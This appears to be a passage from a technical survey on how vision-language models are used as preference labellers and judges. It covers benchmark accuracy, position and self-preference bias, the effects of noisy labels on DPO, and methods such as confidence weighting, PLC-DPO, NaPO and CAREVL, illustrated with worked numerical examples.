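Claim checks locate errors, but they cover only factual accuracy. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) labelled pairs along 21 dimensions, including object location, counting, geometry and privacy. They began with 414,200 pairs from seven existing datasets, among them VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and the human-labelled MM-RLHF. Three open VLMs (Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM-4.5V and InternVL3-78B) added the new labels. Each named the three dimensions most relevant to the question, then compared the two responses on those dimensions and overall. The researchers kept a pair only if all three models agreed with each other and with the original label, which left about 321,000. The preferences are partly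 human in origin, but the dimension labels come from models. Coverage is uneven, with object location accounting for 16.7% of the dimension labels and geometry for 0.4%.

Their reward model, VL-MDR, picks three dimensions from the image and question and combines the response's scores on them:

R = Σ αₖ σ(sₖ),

where sₖ is the score on dimension k, σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the weights αₖ add up to one. Suppose the weights for the horse photograph are 0.6 for attributes such as colour, 0.3 for location and 0.1 for the scene. A description with a blue fence might get 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.45. If correcting the colour raises the first score to 0.9, the reward becomes 0.87, and a developer can see which dimension caused the change.

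VL-MDR scores 73.1% overall on VL-RewardBench, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM of the same size, scores 31.9%. Part of the gain may come from overlapping data, since four of the five datasets behind VL-RewardBench's general and hallucination pairs are also in VL-MDR's training pool.

Yu, Hong and colleagues use a separate checklist, or rubric, for each image and question. Several frontier models draft the items, and another prompt merges the drafts. Each item has a criterion, a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3. For the horses, one item might ask for the fence's colour, with the answer "red" and a weight of 3. A cheaper judge gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the response's score is the weighted sum.

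The judge scores each response three times, and the researchers take the median for every item, which removes occasional errors. If a judge got a right-or-wrong item wrong 20% of the time, independently on each run, the median would be wrong about 10% of the time. But if the judge can't see the fence properly, all three runs will probably be wrong and the median won't help.

The researchers then select pairs with a clear difference. The chosen response must satisfy nearly all the essential items, the rejected response must fail at least one or only partly satisfy two, and the total scores must differ by a minimum amount.

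Across five benchmarks, rubrics raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 71.7% to 74.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 74.9%. Most of the gain came from VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, while results on the other three changed by less than two points. The comparison overstates the small judge's own ability, because the rubrics came from stronger models and served as an answer key. In this sense, rubrics are another way of distilling those models, though they also used human answers where the source data had reliable ones.

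In a separate test, Yu, Hong and colleagues used the same Qwen model as the policy. Pairs chosen only by whether the final answer was correct lowered its average on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8, whereas rubric-based pairs raised it to 82.7. This is a reason to be wary of sorting responses by final answer alone. ByteDance Seed also collects such pairs, but uses them to train a reward model, where they may do less harm.

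### How accurate the judges are

Judges have improved since GPT-4o, though unevenly. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 overall, 62.4 macro | 71.5 | Li, Wei and colleagues; Yasunaga and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.9 macro | 76.8 on knowledge only | Wang, Huo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 macro | 64.6 | Yang and colleagues |
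| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6 macro | 78.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 macro | 82.4 | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 74.4 | 82.2 | Yu, Hong and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3 | 81.9 | Yu, Hong and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5 | 88.8 | Yu, Hong and colleagues |

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports macro averages on VL-RewardBench. Yu, Hong and colleagues probably report overall accuracies, since their results for two older reward models nearly match the overall accuracies published elsewhere. If so, the best score reported without a caveat rose from GPT-4o's 65.8% to GPT-5.4's 78.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher, but Yu, Hong and colleagues suspect that it had seen the benchmark data and leave those scores out of their averages. Both papers date from April 2026, so they don't cover later models.

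A newer model isn't always a better labeller. GPT-5 does worse than GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench. A specialised model's high score on one benchmark also may not carry over to another. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model that scores 82.2% on VL-RewardBench. On their own image benchmark, where a model must pick the response people ranked best of four, it scores 62.5% and GPT-5 scores 87.1%.

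VL-RewardBench is deliberately hard, so GPT-4o's 34% error rate on it does not mean that the model would mislabel a third of an ordinary training set. When Li, Wei and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same kinds of task, Gemini models got more than 95% right. A judge that is wrong on 34% of hard pairs and 5% of the rest would mislabel about 8% of a training set in which a tenth of the pairs are hard.

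The 5% figure isn't safe to assume either. Two responses sampled from one model are often close in quality, and as the learner improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. Requiring a minimum score gap removes some of these close pairs, but also removes examples that might have taught the learner most. Errors also cluster by subject. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present, which labels meant to reduce hallucination have to get right. How much the wrong labels harm training depends partly on whether they follow a pattern.

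VL-RewardBench predicts a judge's usefulness to some extent. Li, Wei and colleagues ran the best-of-eight exam test described earlier with six judges, and the judges' accuracy on the benchmark correlated at above 0.9 with the improvement they brought. Six judges is a small sample, and choosing among exam answers differs from labelling descriptions, but the result suggests that developers can use the benchmark to choose between labellers.

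### Position bias and preference for related models

A model judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the two responses, which is usually called position bias. Suppose a judge decides 80% of pairs correctly on their content and picks whichever response comes first in the rest. If the order is random, it mislabels 10% of the pairs, and a single run doesn't show which ones. Asking in both orders identifies the full 20% that the judge decides by position, because its verdict changes when the responses swap places. The developer can then drop those pairs or count them as ties, but this takes twice as many queries to the judge.

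Li, Wei and colleagues shuffle the order several times and take a majority vote. GPT-4o's macro accuracy rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven. But going from one vote to five lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen2-VL-72B and by 2.6 for Molmo-72B, another open model. Voting favors the answer a judge gives most often, even if it is wrong. If each vote is right 45% of the time and the votes are independent, a majority of five is right only 41% of the time. On hard pairs, where open judges often do worse than chance, more votes can therefore make the labels worse.

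A judge may also prefer its own responses or those of related models. Li, Wei and colleagues cite research on text in which language models recognised and favoured their own writing. This bias is hard to measure in VLFeedback, where GPT-4V gave its own responses an average of 4.70 and those of the next-best model 3.98. GPT-4V was probably the best of the twelve models, so some of the gap is deserved, but Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some may be bias. The 83.1% agreement with people doesn't rule this out, because only about a sixth of the possible pairs include a GPT-4V response. A better test would compare GPT-4V's lead in its own ratings with its lead in human ratings of the same responses.

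The same bias can affect evaluation. GPT-5 scored 87.1% on Yang and colleagues' image benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.9%, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini wrote two of the eight responses that people ranked for each question. If people often put GPT-5's response first, a judge that favours its own writing would look more accurate than it is. Several of the benchmarks Li, Lin and Pei used rely on GPT-4 to grade answers. They chose Gemini as the labeller partly so that their model wouldn't learn GPT-4's preferences and then be graded by GPT-4.

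Sampling both responses from one model, as RLAIF-V does, largely removes the advantage of authorship, because neither response comes from a model more closely related to the judge. However, the model and the judge can still make the same mistakes. If OmniLMM mistakes the red fence for a blue one, it can write "blue" in its description and then answer "yes" when asked whether the fence is blue. A labeller from another family, trained on different images, would be more likely to catch the mistake.

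## Why low-confidence pairs harm direct distillation

Direct distillation treats every label alike, however confident the labeller was. Suppose that, for a photograph of horses at dusk, the labeller gives the caption with a blue fence a probability of 0.6 and the correct caption 0.4. The training pair records only that the labeller preferred the blue-fence caption.

### Four measures of confidence

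The easiest measure of confidence to compute is the label's own probability. A judge model assigns a probability to each letter it could write, and a scalar reward model's score difference can be converted to a probability with σ. These probabilities are useful if the labeller is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels it gives with a probability of 0.9 are correct. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee calibration. In one example from *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a small text model compared two replies to someone who wanted to get away with not paying taxes. Neither reply answered the request, but the model preferred one with a confidence of 0.9999, while the human label favoured the other.

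With several annotators, a developer can measure confidence by the vote margin, the winner's lead divided by the number of votes. A two-to-one vote gives 1/3 and a unanimous one gives 1. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a unanimous verdict is right about 98% of the time. But VLMs often learn from similar images and text, so three may agree because they make the same mistake.

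The other two measures need only one judge. The developer can swap the order of the responses and check whether the verdict changes, which reveals verdicts that depend on position. Or the developer can sample the verdict several times and count how often the judge gives the same answer, which reveals verdicts that depend on chance. Neither measure detects a consistent error, so a judge that always mistakes the red fence for a blue one will look completely confident.

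Low confidence can also be correct. If two captions are equally good, a preference probability near one half describes them accurately, and the mistake is to label one the winner and the other the loser.

### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose one response is clearly better, but the label flips at random with probability ε. Let m be the margin, the better response's reward minus the worse one's. In DPO, m is the whole expression inside the outer σ. The average loss is

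−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Its slope is σ(m) − (1 − ε), so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − ε, which gives

m = log((1 − ε)/ε).

With 10% of labels flipped, the margin that minimizes the loss is 2.20. With 34% flipped, which matches GPT-4o's error rate on VL-RewardBench, the best margin is 0.66, and with 50% flipped it is zero. With no flips there is no finite optimum, because a larger margin always lowers the loss.

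Random label flips therefore weaken the preference but don't reverse it, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. In this idealised case, a developer could compensate with more data.

Wrong labels do more harm in real training, because most pairs appear with only one label and a large model can memorise it. Each pair pushes on the margin with a strength of one minus the probability that the learner gives to the labelled winner. At a margin of 2.20, each correct label pushes with a strength of 0.10 and each flipped one pushes back with 0.90, so the two sides balance when there are nine correct labels for every flipped one. If training continues, the learner can lower the loss further by memorising the individual mistakes. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off in the logarithmic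 loss, which concentrates on examples the model gets wrong and so makes it learn quickly but also overfit noisy labels.

### Errors with a pattern teach the pattern

Now take a labeller with the same 34% error rate but a bias towards longer descriptions. Suppose it errs on 5% of pairs when the accurate description is the longer one and on 63% when the accurate one is shorter, and that the two cases are equally common. The formula gives a best margin of 2.94 in the first case and −0.53 in the second. A reward model that fits both has learned

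r = 1.21 × (accurate) + 1.74 × (longer),

where each bracket is 1 if the description has that property and 0 if not. Length now counts for more than accuracy, and a long description with a blue fence beats a short correct one.

Pairs that are ambiguous because of the image are likely to produce this kind of error. When the fence is plainly visible, the labeller can judge by its colour, whatever the wording. At dusk, the labeller has little to go on except the text and its general knowledge of fences, so in pair after pair it favours the more detailed description, the more typical object and the more confident tone, which biases the labels in one direction.

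Experiments on how VLMs answer questions support part of this explanation. Zhang, Tang and colleagues hid a picture of a polar bear from a VLM and asked whether the bear was white. The model answered that it was brown, as most bears are. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model relied on language in a similar way for small details in images it could see, such as people in the distant background. Neither team tested VLMs as labellers. The closest evidence on labelling is that GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance on whether an object is present, though this is probably partly because hard pairs were selected for VL-RewardBench.

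### Five treatments of one doubtful pair

The dusk photograph shows how the usual remedies differ. Let m now be the policy's margin in favour of the labelled winner, the blue-fence caption, and let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary DPO loss. At the start of training, m is zero.

| Treatment | Loss for this pair | Initial push towards "blue" | Margin at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | ℓ(m) | 0.50 | Never |
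| Discard | None | 0 | Not applicable |
| Weight by confidence | 0.2 ℓ(m) | 0.10 | Never |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.4 | 0.6 ℓ(m) + 0.4 ℓ(−m) | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | [0.9 ℓ(m) − 0.1 ℓ(−m)] / 0.8 | 0.63 | Never |

The weight of 0.2 comes from rescaling the label's probability, 2 × (0.6 − 0.5), so that a coin flip counts for nothing and a certain label counts in full. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed, softens the label instead:

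(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m).

Both methods initially push the policy towards "blue" equally hard. Weighting slows the policy's movement but sets no limit on it, while conservative DPO stops it at a margin of 0.41, where the policy's preference matches the labeller's 60%. Developers usually set one ε for the whole dataset, but the formula also works with a separate value for each pair, as in this example.

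Robust DPO, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), corrects for a known rate of random flips:

[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Flipping a label swaps ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m). When the loss is averaged over flipped and unflipped labels, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving the loss that correct labels would have given. This works for the dataset as a whole but can worsen the effect of a single pair. In the example, robust DPO pushes the model towards "blue" harder than ordinary DPO does and relies on correctly labelled pairs elsewhere to compensate. If the errors follow a pattern, those other pairs may contain the same error.

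Both methods also depend on choosing ε well. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) compared conservative DPO with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, a text dataset labelled by GPT-4, without adding any errors. Conservative DPO did worse in 18 of 21 comparisons, which suggests that softening every label hurts performance when most are good enough. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, robust DPO without confidence weights did slightly worse on average than ordinary DPO on labels from small text models. But the researchers had set ε to 0.1, while the labels from these DPO-trained models differed from human labels on nearly half of the HH-RLHF pairs.

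### Relabelling during training

Cho and colleagues' own method, PLC-DPO, lets the policy overrule a label. For each pair it takes the DPO margin, subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation. The result, z, is strongly negative when the policy disagrees with the label much more than it usually does. Three scores follow:

- clean: log π(clean) + z/τ₁
- flip: log π(flip) − z/τ₁
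- tie: log π(tie) − |z|/τ₂

The π terms are starting weights, and the two τ values control how quickly the scores respond to z. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which sum to one, on three losses: ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. The method mixes this corrected loss with ordinary DPO and relies on it more when one of the three weights dominates. Training starts with ordinary DPO alone because the margins carry little information at first.

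Suppose that by mid-training the policy has learned from other pairs to favour the red fence, with m and z both at −1. With equal starting weights and both τ values at 1, the flip weight is 0.79 and the other two are 0.11 each. At full correction strength, the push towards "blue" falls from 0.73 under ordinary DPO to about 0.20. Only a stronger disagreement, such as −2, would reverse the push.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's responses beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. The judge was a text reward model from the Skywork project described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave PLC-DPO a similar win rate of 56.8% on 200 questions, but the best rival reached 56.5% there. Cho and colleagues also swapped the labels of 30% of the training pairs. PLC-DPO still beat a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original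 labels 61.9% of the time, on a set of 80 questions. (It scored higher, at 71.3%, with 20% of labels swapped, so differences of several points on this set may well be chance.)

The method detects flipped labels only moderately well. With 20% of labels swapped, a swapped pair got a higher flip weight than an unswapped one about 73% of the time. It detects ties even less well. On a separate set with several human verdicts per pair, the average tie weight was 0.08 when people were unanimous and 0.10 when most called a tie. In one test, removing the tie option lowered the average win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 7.4 points for removing the flip option.

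All these experiments used text. Images pose a further problem because the policy and its reference model can share systematic errors, a risk Cho and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. If the policy also sees the fence as blue, the margin is positive and the wrong label counts as clean.

### Two methods for vision-language models

Zhang, Tang and colleagues designed a loss for pairs whose rejected response comes from a VLM that can't see either the image or the question. Sometimes this response is no worse than the preferred one, contrary to the assumption behind these pairs. For example, a model can correctly guess "brown" for a hidden photograph of a brown bear, and training on the pair then teaches the policy to avoid a correct answer. Like the labelling errors above, these lucky guesses follow a pattern, as they happen mostly with typical objects.

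Their loss, called noise-aware preference optimization (NaPO), is

(1 − σ(m)^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, the NaPO loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss, and at q = 1 it is 1 − σ(m). If the policy gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.1, the gradient with respect to m has magnitude 0.90 under DPO and 0.09 under NaPO with q = 1. Labels that strongly contradict the policy therefore affect it much less, but it also learns more slowly from hard pairs with correct labels. Zhang, Tang and colleagues checked 100 automatically built responses by hand and found that the noisy ones tended to have smaller margins, so they raise q when a training batch has a low average margin.

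The comparison between NaPO and DPO used LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on the RLAIF-V dataset with the extra pairs added. On VLind-Bench, which tests whether a VLM answers from the image or from prior knowledge, DPO scored 32.2 on language priors, NaPO scored 38.2, and NaPO with a separate scheme for balancing the different kinds of pair scored 44.0. The balancing scheme therefore accounted for about half of the difference between the full method and DPO. The effect on hallucination was small. With NaPO but no balancing, 27.7% of descriptions mentioned an absent object, compared with 29.0% with DPO, a difference of four descriptions out of 300.

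Zhang, Mao and colleagues' method, UE-DPO, deals with a different uncertainty. It looks for words that the learner is unsure of and takes the preference label as correct. First it blurs the image and records which word the model would choose next. Then it restores the image and computes

u = logit(word chosen from the blurred image) − logit(word in the response),

where a logit is the model's raw score for a word before conversion to a probability. Suppose the blurred photograph leads the model to "brown" for the fence. If "brown" still outscores "red" with the clear image, u is positive, and the model is failing to use what the image shows. UE-DPO increases the weight of such words in the chosen response by up to 30% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It considers only the 40% of words whose scores gain least from the clear image. In rejected responses it reduces the penalty on words that do depend on the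 image, so that the model doesn't unlearn correct details.

With the human corrections from RLHF-V, UE-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, to 17.4%, against 22.9% for ordinary DPO. With RLAIF-V's model-made labels, the gain was much smaller (12.5% against 13.4%), although there was also less room for improvement. UE-DPO trains harder on words the model is unsure of, which makes sense only if the annotator was confident and right. If the chosen caption wrongly says "blue" and the model is unsure of that word, UE-DPO trains harder on the mistake.

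### A weak annotator weighted by its confidence

Weighting by confidence has its best results in work on weak annotators. That work goes back to weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had a weak model supervise a strong one as a stand-in for people supervising future models whose work they can't reliably check. The hope is that weak labels can draw out abilities the strong model already has. Tao and Li (2025) applied this to preferences and found that labels from a text model with 125 million parameters sometimes worked as well as human ones.

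*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, adds the confidence weight to this recipe. The method, CW-PO, has three steps. A small text model learns to score responses from 30% of a dataset's human labels, using a Bradley-Terry loss. It then labels the other 70%. Finally, a larger model trains on those new labels, with each pair's loss multiplied by

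C = 2 × (σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − 0.5),

the same weight that gave 0.2 for the dusk photograph. The version that uses the DPO loss is CW-DPO. (A CVPR 2026 paper on VLMs uses the name CW-DPO for an unrelated method.)

The researchers first tried training on only the highest-confidence pairs. On questions about harmlessness, a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 72.3% after training on the most confident 30% of the weak labels, 67.4% with all of them and 66.2% with human labels for the same pairs. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rates the trained model's response above the model's response from before preference training.

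They then compared the weighted method with training on every human label in the dataset, including the 30% used to train the small model. The scores are percentages.

| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, CW-DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
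| HH-RLHF, combined | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| TL;DR summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

CW-DPO wins seven of the eight comparisons. The researchers also report that 20% of the human labels are enough, based on a result of 70.3% against 69.7%. That difference is effectively a tie, because they ran each experiment once and scores often varied by several points between different thirds of the test set.

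It is surprising that the method works, because the small annotators agree with people on only about 64% of the HH-RLHF pairs. One likely reason is that the human labels are noisy too. In one of the paper's low-confidence examples, both responses read "You're welcome," so any label would be arbitrary. A model trained on thousands of labels averages out some of this noise, and its confidence identifies the pairs with a clear difference. The results may also be inflated because the evaluating reward model and the small annotator, which is itself a reward model, favour the same features. GPT-4 as judge also preferred the weighted method on average, which makes this less likely, but no people evaluated the results.

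Confidence weighting gave much less protection when the annotator was unreliable. The researchers deliberately mislabelled part of the annotator's training data so that it preferred harmful responses. As the mislabelled share rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it. Weighting made the decline smaller, but an annotator that has learned the wrong preference can still be confident in it.

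A second failure matters more for VLMs. When the small annotator labelled new responses that the larger model wrote during training, the score on HH-RLHF was 55.1% with confidence weighting and 56.3% without it, against 85.3% with a dedicated reward model. The new responses were unlike those the annotator had learned from, and its confidence was not a useful guide to its errors. Methods such as RLAIF-V rely on responses from the model being trained, so a weak annotator for images would also have to label responses unlike those it had learned from.

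Images add a difficulty that these experiments couldn't test, because the small text model had access to its whole input. A small VLM that can't make out the fence, or an annotator that reads only a caption, lacks the evidence needed to judge the pair, but may still be confident because one description sounds more plausible. Averaging over many labels helps it learn what people generally like, but not the colour of this fence. The method also needs human labels to start with. Thirty per cent of HH-RLHF is about 21,000 comparisons, twice as many as LLaVA-RLHF collected.

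### What discarding costs

Discarding low-confidence pairs is the simplest remedy and needs no change to the loss, but it removes some kinds of pairs much more than others. Suppose a set has 800 pairs about large, obvious objects and 200 about small details, and the labeller is confident on 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. Keeping only the confident pairs removes 22% of the data overall but 70% of the pairs about details, whose share of the set falls from 20% to under 8%. The learner then gets the least practice on the questions that VLMs most often get wrong, and it still trains on the pairs that the labeller confidently mislabelled.

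The CW-PO experiments give some idea of how much discarding low-confidence pairs hurts performance. On helpfulness, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.2% when it trained on the most confident 40% of pairs and 70.8% when it trained on all of them with weights. For the smaller model on harmlessness, the best cutoff came within a point of weighting. The best cutoff also varied between datasets, so a developer can't copy it from a published result. The researchers didn't sort the discarded pairs by difficulty, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from losing hard examples and how much from having less data.

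Weighting keeps every pair but gives low-confidence pairs less influence. A label with a probability of 0.6, for example, retains only a fifth of its weight. Neither weighting nor discarding these pairs adds information about the fence. That information has to come from a labeller that can see the fence or from a new pair of responses that is easier to judge, which is why CAREVL reuses its low-confidence pairs instead of discarding them.

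## Sorting pairs by agreement and rebuilding the doubtful ones

CAREVL (Dai et al., March 2025) trains a generative judge that gives reasons for its verdicts. It starts from direct distillation, with GPT-4o as the labeller, then adds a check of GPT-4o's labels by text-only reward models. Pairs that fail the check go into a second round of training.

### How the votes sort the pairs

GPT-4o first compares the two responses using the image. Five text-only reward models then vote on the same pair. They are weak annotators because they read a caption instead of seeing the image. A pair is high-confidence if at least four of the five agree with GPT-4o, and low-confidence otherwise.

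In the photograph of the horses at dusk, the fence is red, and the two responses differ only in whether they call it red or blue. The table shows what happens to this pair under different votes.

| Votes of the text models | GPT-4o's choice | Group | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 for red | Red | High-confidence | Red |
| 3–2 for red | Blue | Low-confidence | Blue, from GPT-4o |
| 5–0 for blue | Red | Low-confidence | Blue, from the voters |

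In the first case, one dissenting vote doesn't change the label. In the second, the vote is too close to overrule GPT-4o, so the pair keeps GPT-4o's label, as it would under direct distillation. In the third, the voters overrule GPT-4o.

The third rule is odd because it changes a label only when models that haven't seen the image contradict the model that has. This makes sense for mistakes that show up in the text, such as a response that ignores the question, or when GPT-4o has picked whichever response came first. It makes much less sense for the colour of the fence. If the caption reads "Two horses stand by a fence at dusk", the voters have no information about the colour, so a 5–0 vote reflects only their preference for certain wording.

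### From doubtful pairs to pairs of judgements

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to write judgements, using 60,000 high-confidence pairs. They froze its vision encoder, the part that turns the image into numbers, so training could improve how the model uses the encoder's output but not how much detail the encoder captures.

The fine-tuned model then wrote ten judgements for each of 15,000 low-confidence pairs. A judgement counted as correct if it picked the response that the final label favoured. CAREVL makes its self-generated pairs from these judgements. The two horse captions stay fixed as part of the input, and the chosen and rejected texts are both arguments about which caption is better. This is easy to miss because the published algorithm uses the letter r for both answers and judgements. The resulting data train a judge, so a developer who wants to improve a model that describes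 photographs would still have to use the judge to label or select descriptions.

Each judgement gets a score from 0 to 100, with up to 25 points each for relevance to the question and image, factual accuracy, reasoning, and clarity. The scoring prompt includes the question, a caption, both responses, the label and the judgement. For 15,000 pairs, this means scoring 150,000 judgements, twice the number of labels GPT-4o originally supplied.

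The highest-scoring correct judgement becomes the chosen text. Dai and colleagues compared several ways of picking the rejected text. Suppose seven of the ten judgements about the dusk photograph correctly favour the red fence and three favour the blue.

| Rejected judgements | Number in this example | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring wrong one | 1 | Little change |
| The highest-scoring wrong one | 1 | Better than the lowest-scoring |
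| All the wrong ones | 3 | Marked improvement |
| Everything except the best correct one ("Best-to-Worse") | 9 | Best |

The first result fits how DPO works. A very bad judgement is easy to tell from a very good one, so the margin grows quickly and the model soon learns nothing more from the pair. Best-to-Worse selection goes furthest towards pairs that are harder to tell apart. In the example, six of its nine rejected judgements reach the right verdict, and the model learns to avoid them because their reasoning scored lower. Dai and colleagues suggest that such judgements often contain small hallucinations or logical errors that checking only the verdict would miss.

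The loss is standard DPO with β set to 0.01, which lets the policy move far from the reference model. For example, the loss on one pair would fall from 0.69 to 0.22 if the policy doubled the probability of each of 100 tokens in the chosen judgement and halved the probability of each of 100 tokens in the rejected one.

Best-to-Worse selection also repeats any labelling mistake. If the voters wrongly changed the label to "blue", the best argument for the blue fence becomes the chosen text in all nine pairs, and every argument for the red fence is rejected. Scoring won't necessarily reveal the mistake, because the prompt presents the wrong label as the reference choice.

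### Results with three models

Dai and colleagues applied the method to three VLMs. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training.

| Model | VL-RewardBench, overall | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.6 → 68.7 | 55.0 → 69.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28.3 → 67.8 | 32.9 → 67.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 42.9 → above 68.7 | 49.4 → 70.0 |

The final scores are good for models of this size in early 2025. The LLaVA-OneVision version beats LLaVA-Critic on VL-RewardBench, though both start from the same model and LLaVA-Critic was trained on more examples (113,000 against 75,000). On MLLM-as-a-Judge the two are about level, at 69.0% for the LLaVA-OneVision version and 68.9% for LLaVA-Critic.

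The improvements on VL-RewardBench look larger than they are. Qwen2-VL-7B and an earlier version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B helped filter the benchmark's pairs, so both models started far below the roughly 50% they would have scored by guessing.

It is also unclear why the student outscores its teacher on general requests, where the trained Qwen2-VL-7B gets 74.2% and GPT-4o gets 49.1%. The text reward models may have added useful information about what people like in a response. But CAREVL's training data and VL-RewardBench share two sources, VLFeedback and RLHF-V, and similar examples in both could raise the score. General requests are also the smallest category, with 183 pairs, so the 74.2% has a margin of error of about six points. Retraining without the shared sources would show how much of the lead depends on them.

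### Which step produced the gain

To isolate the effect of each step, Dai and colleagues removed the steps one after another from the Qwen2-VL-7B version. The table lists the runs in the order the method adds the steps. The last column gives overall accuracy, recalculated from the category scores weighted by the number of pairs in each category.

| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall, as published | Overall, recalculated |
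|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o's labels alone | 48.7 | 46.5 | 55.3 | 49.8 | 49.1 |
| With the filter | 56.1 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| With DPO on random wrong judgements | 54.2 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 54.9 | 55.2 |
| With Best-to-Worse selection | 74.2 | 66.3 | 56.3 | 67.8 | 64.9 |

Direct distillation gets the model to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. The full method adds 18.0 points, of which 4.5 come from the filter, 0.6 from ordinary DPO and 12.9 from Best-to-Worse selection. Nearly three quarters of the gain over direct distillation therefore comes from the choice of rejected judgements, although the paper presents CAREVL mainly as a way to use captions and confidence.

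Best-to-Worse selection also accounts for the largest share of the gain in the recalculated figures, at 9.7 points, but ordinary DPO, at 3.2, is slightly ahead of the filter, at 3.0. The published overall score for the filter run is hard to reconcile with the rest of its row, because ordinary DPO then raised accuracy on hallucination by 5.3 points, and hallucination makes up 60% of the benchmark. VL-RewardBench's own results contain similar mismatches of up to 1.7 points for these models, so the cause may be how evaluators count unusable outputs. The macro averages do match the category scores, and Best-to-Worse selection accounts for 10.5 of the 15.5 points gained on that measure.

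Dai and colleagues also write that removing DPO lowers every metric, but in their table the general score rises from 54.2% to 56.1% without it. That is a difference of three or four pairs and probably means nothing, but it does suggest that ordinary DPO contributed little outside hallucination. They averaged each result over five rounds of inference. This reduces random variation in the model's answers but not in training, so a gap of a point or two between runs could disappear with a different training seed.

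It's less clear why Best-to-Worse selection works so well. It rejects different judgements from the weaker options, but it also rejects more of them. In the dusk example it makes nine training pairs from ten judgements, while rejecting a single wrong judgement makes one. It also makes nine pairs when all ten judgements are correct, a case the other options have to skip because there is no wrong judgement to reject. Rejecting all the wrong judgements also brought a marked improvement, which suggests that quantity matters. A fair test would give every option the same number of DPO pairs.

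Length is another possible explanation. The scoring prompt repeatedly calls for detailed and thorough reasoning, so the best-scoring judgement may often be the longest. Li, Xie and colleagues checked this for VLFeedback by always preferring the longest response, and the same test would work here with judgements.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Dai and colleagues never applied the second stage to high-confidence pairs. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the gain came from rebuilding doubtful pairs or whether ten scored judgements would have helped as much on any 15,000 pairs. The second explanation is quite plausible, because confident pairs should have more accurate labels and Best-to-Worse selection depends heavily on the label. However, the fine-tuned model has already trained on those pairs, so its judgements of them might vary less. A developer with a limited budget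 could try Best-to-Worse selection first, on pairs with reliable labels, and add the voters only if they improve the results further.

### How much five votes are worth

Suppose each text model is right on 80% of pairs and GPT-4o on 85%, and all six make mistakes independently. The chance that at least four of the five voters are right is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.737,

and the chance that at least four are wrong is

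5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.007.

Once GPT-4o also has to agree, only about one high-confidence label in 600 is wrong.

But the voters all read the same caption. Suppose that on 10% of pairs the caption omits or misstates the deciding detail, and all five voters pick the worse response. Each voter is still right 80% of the time overall, because it is right on about 89% of the remaining pairs, where the votes stay independent. GPT-4o's errors are independent in both versions of the example.

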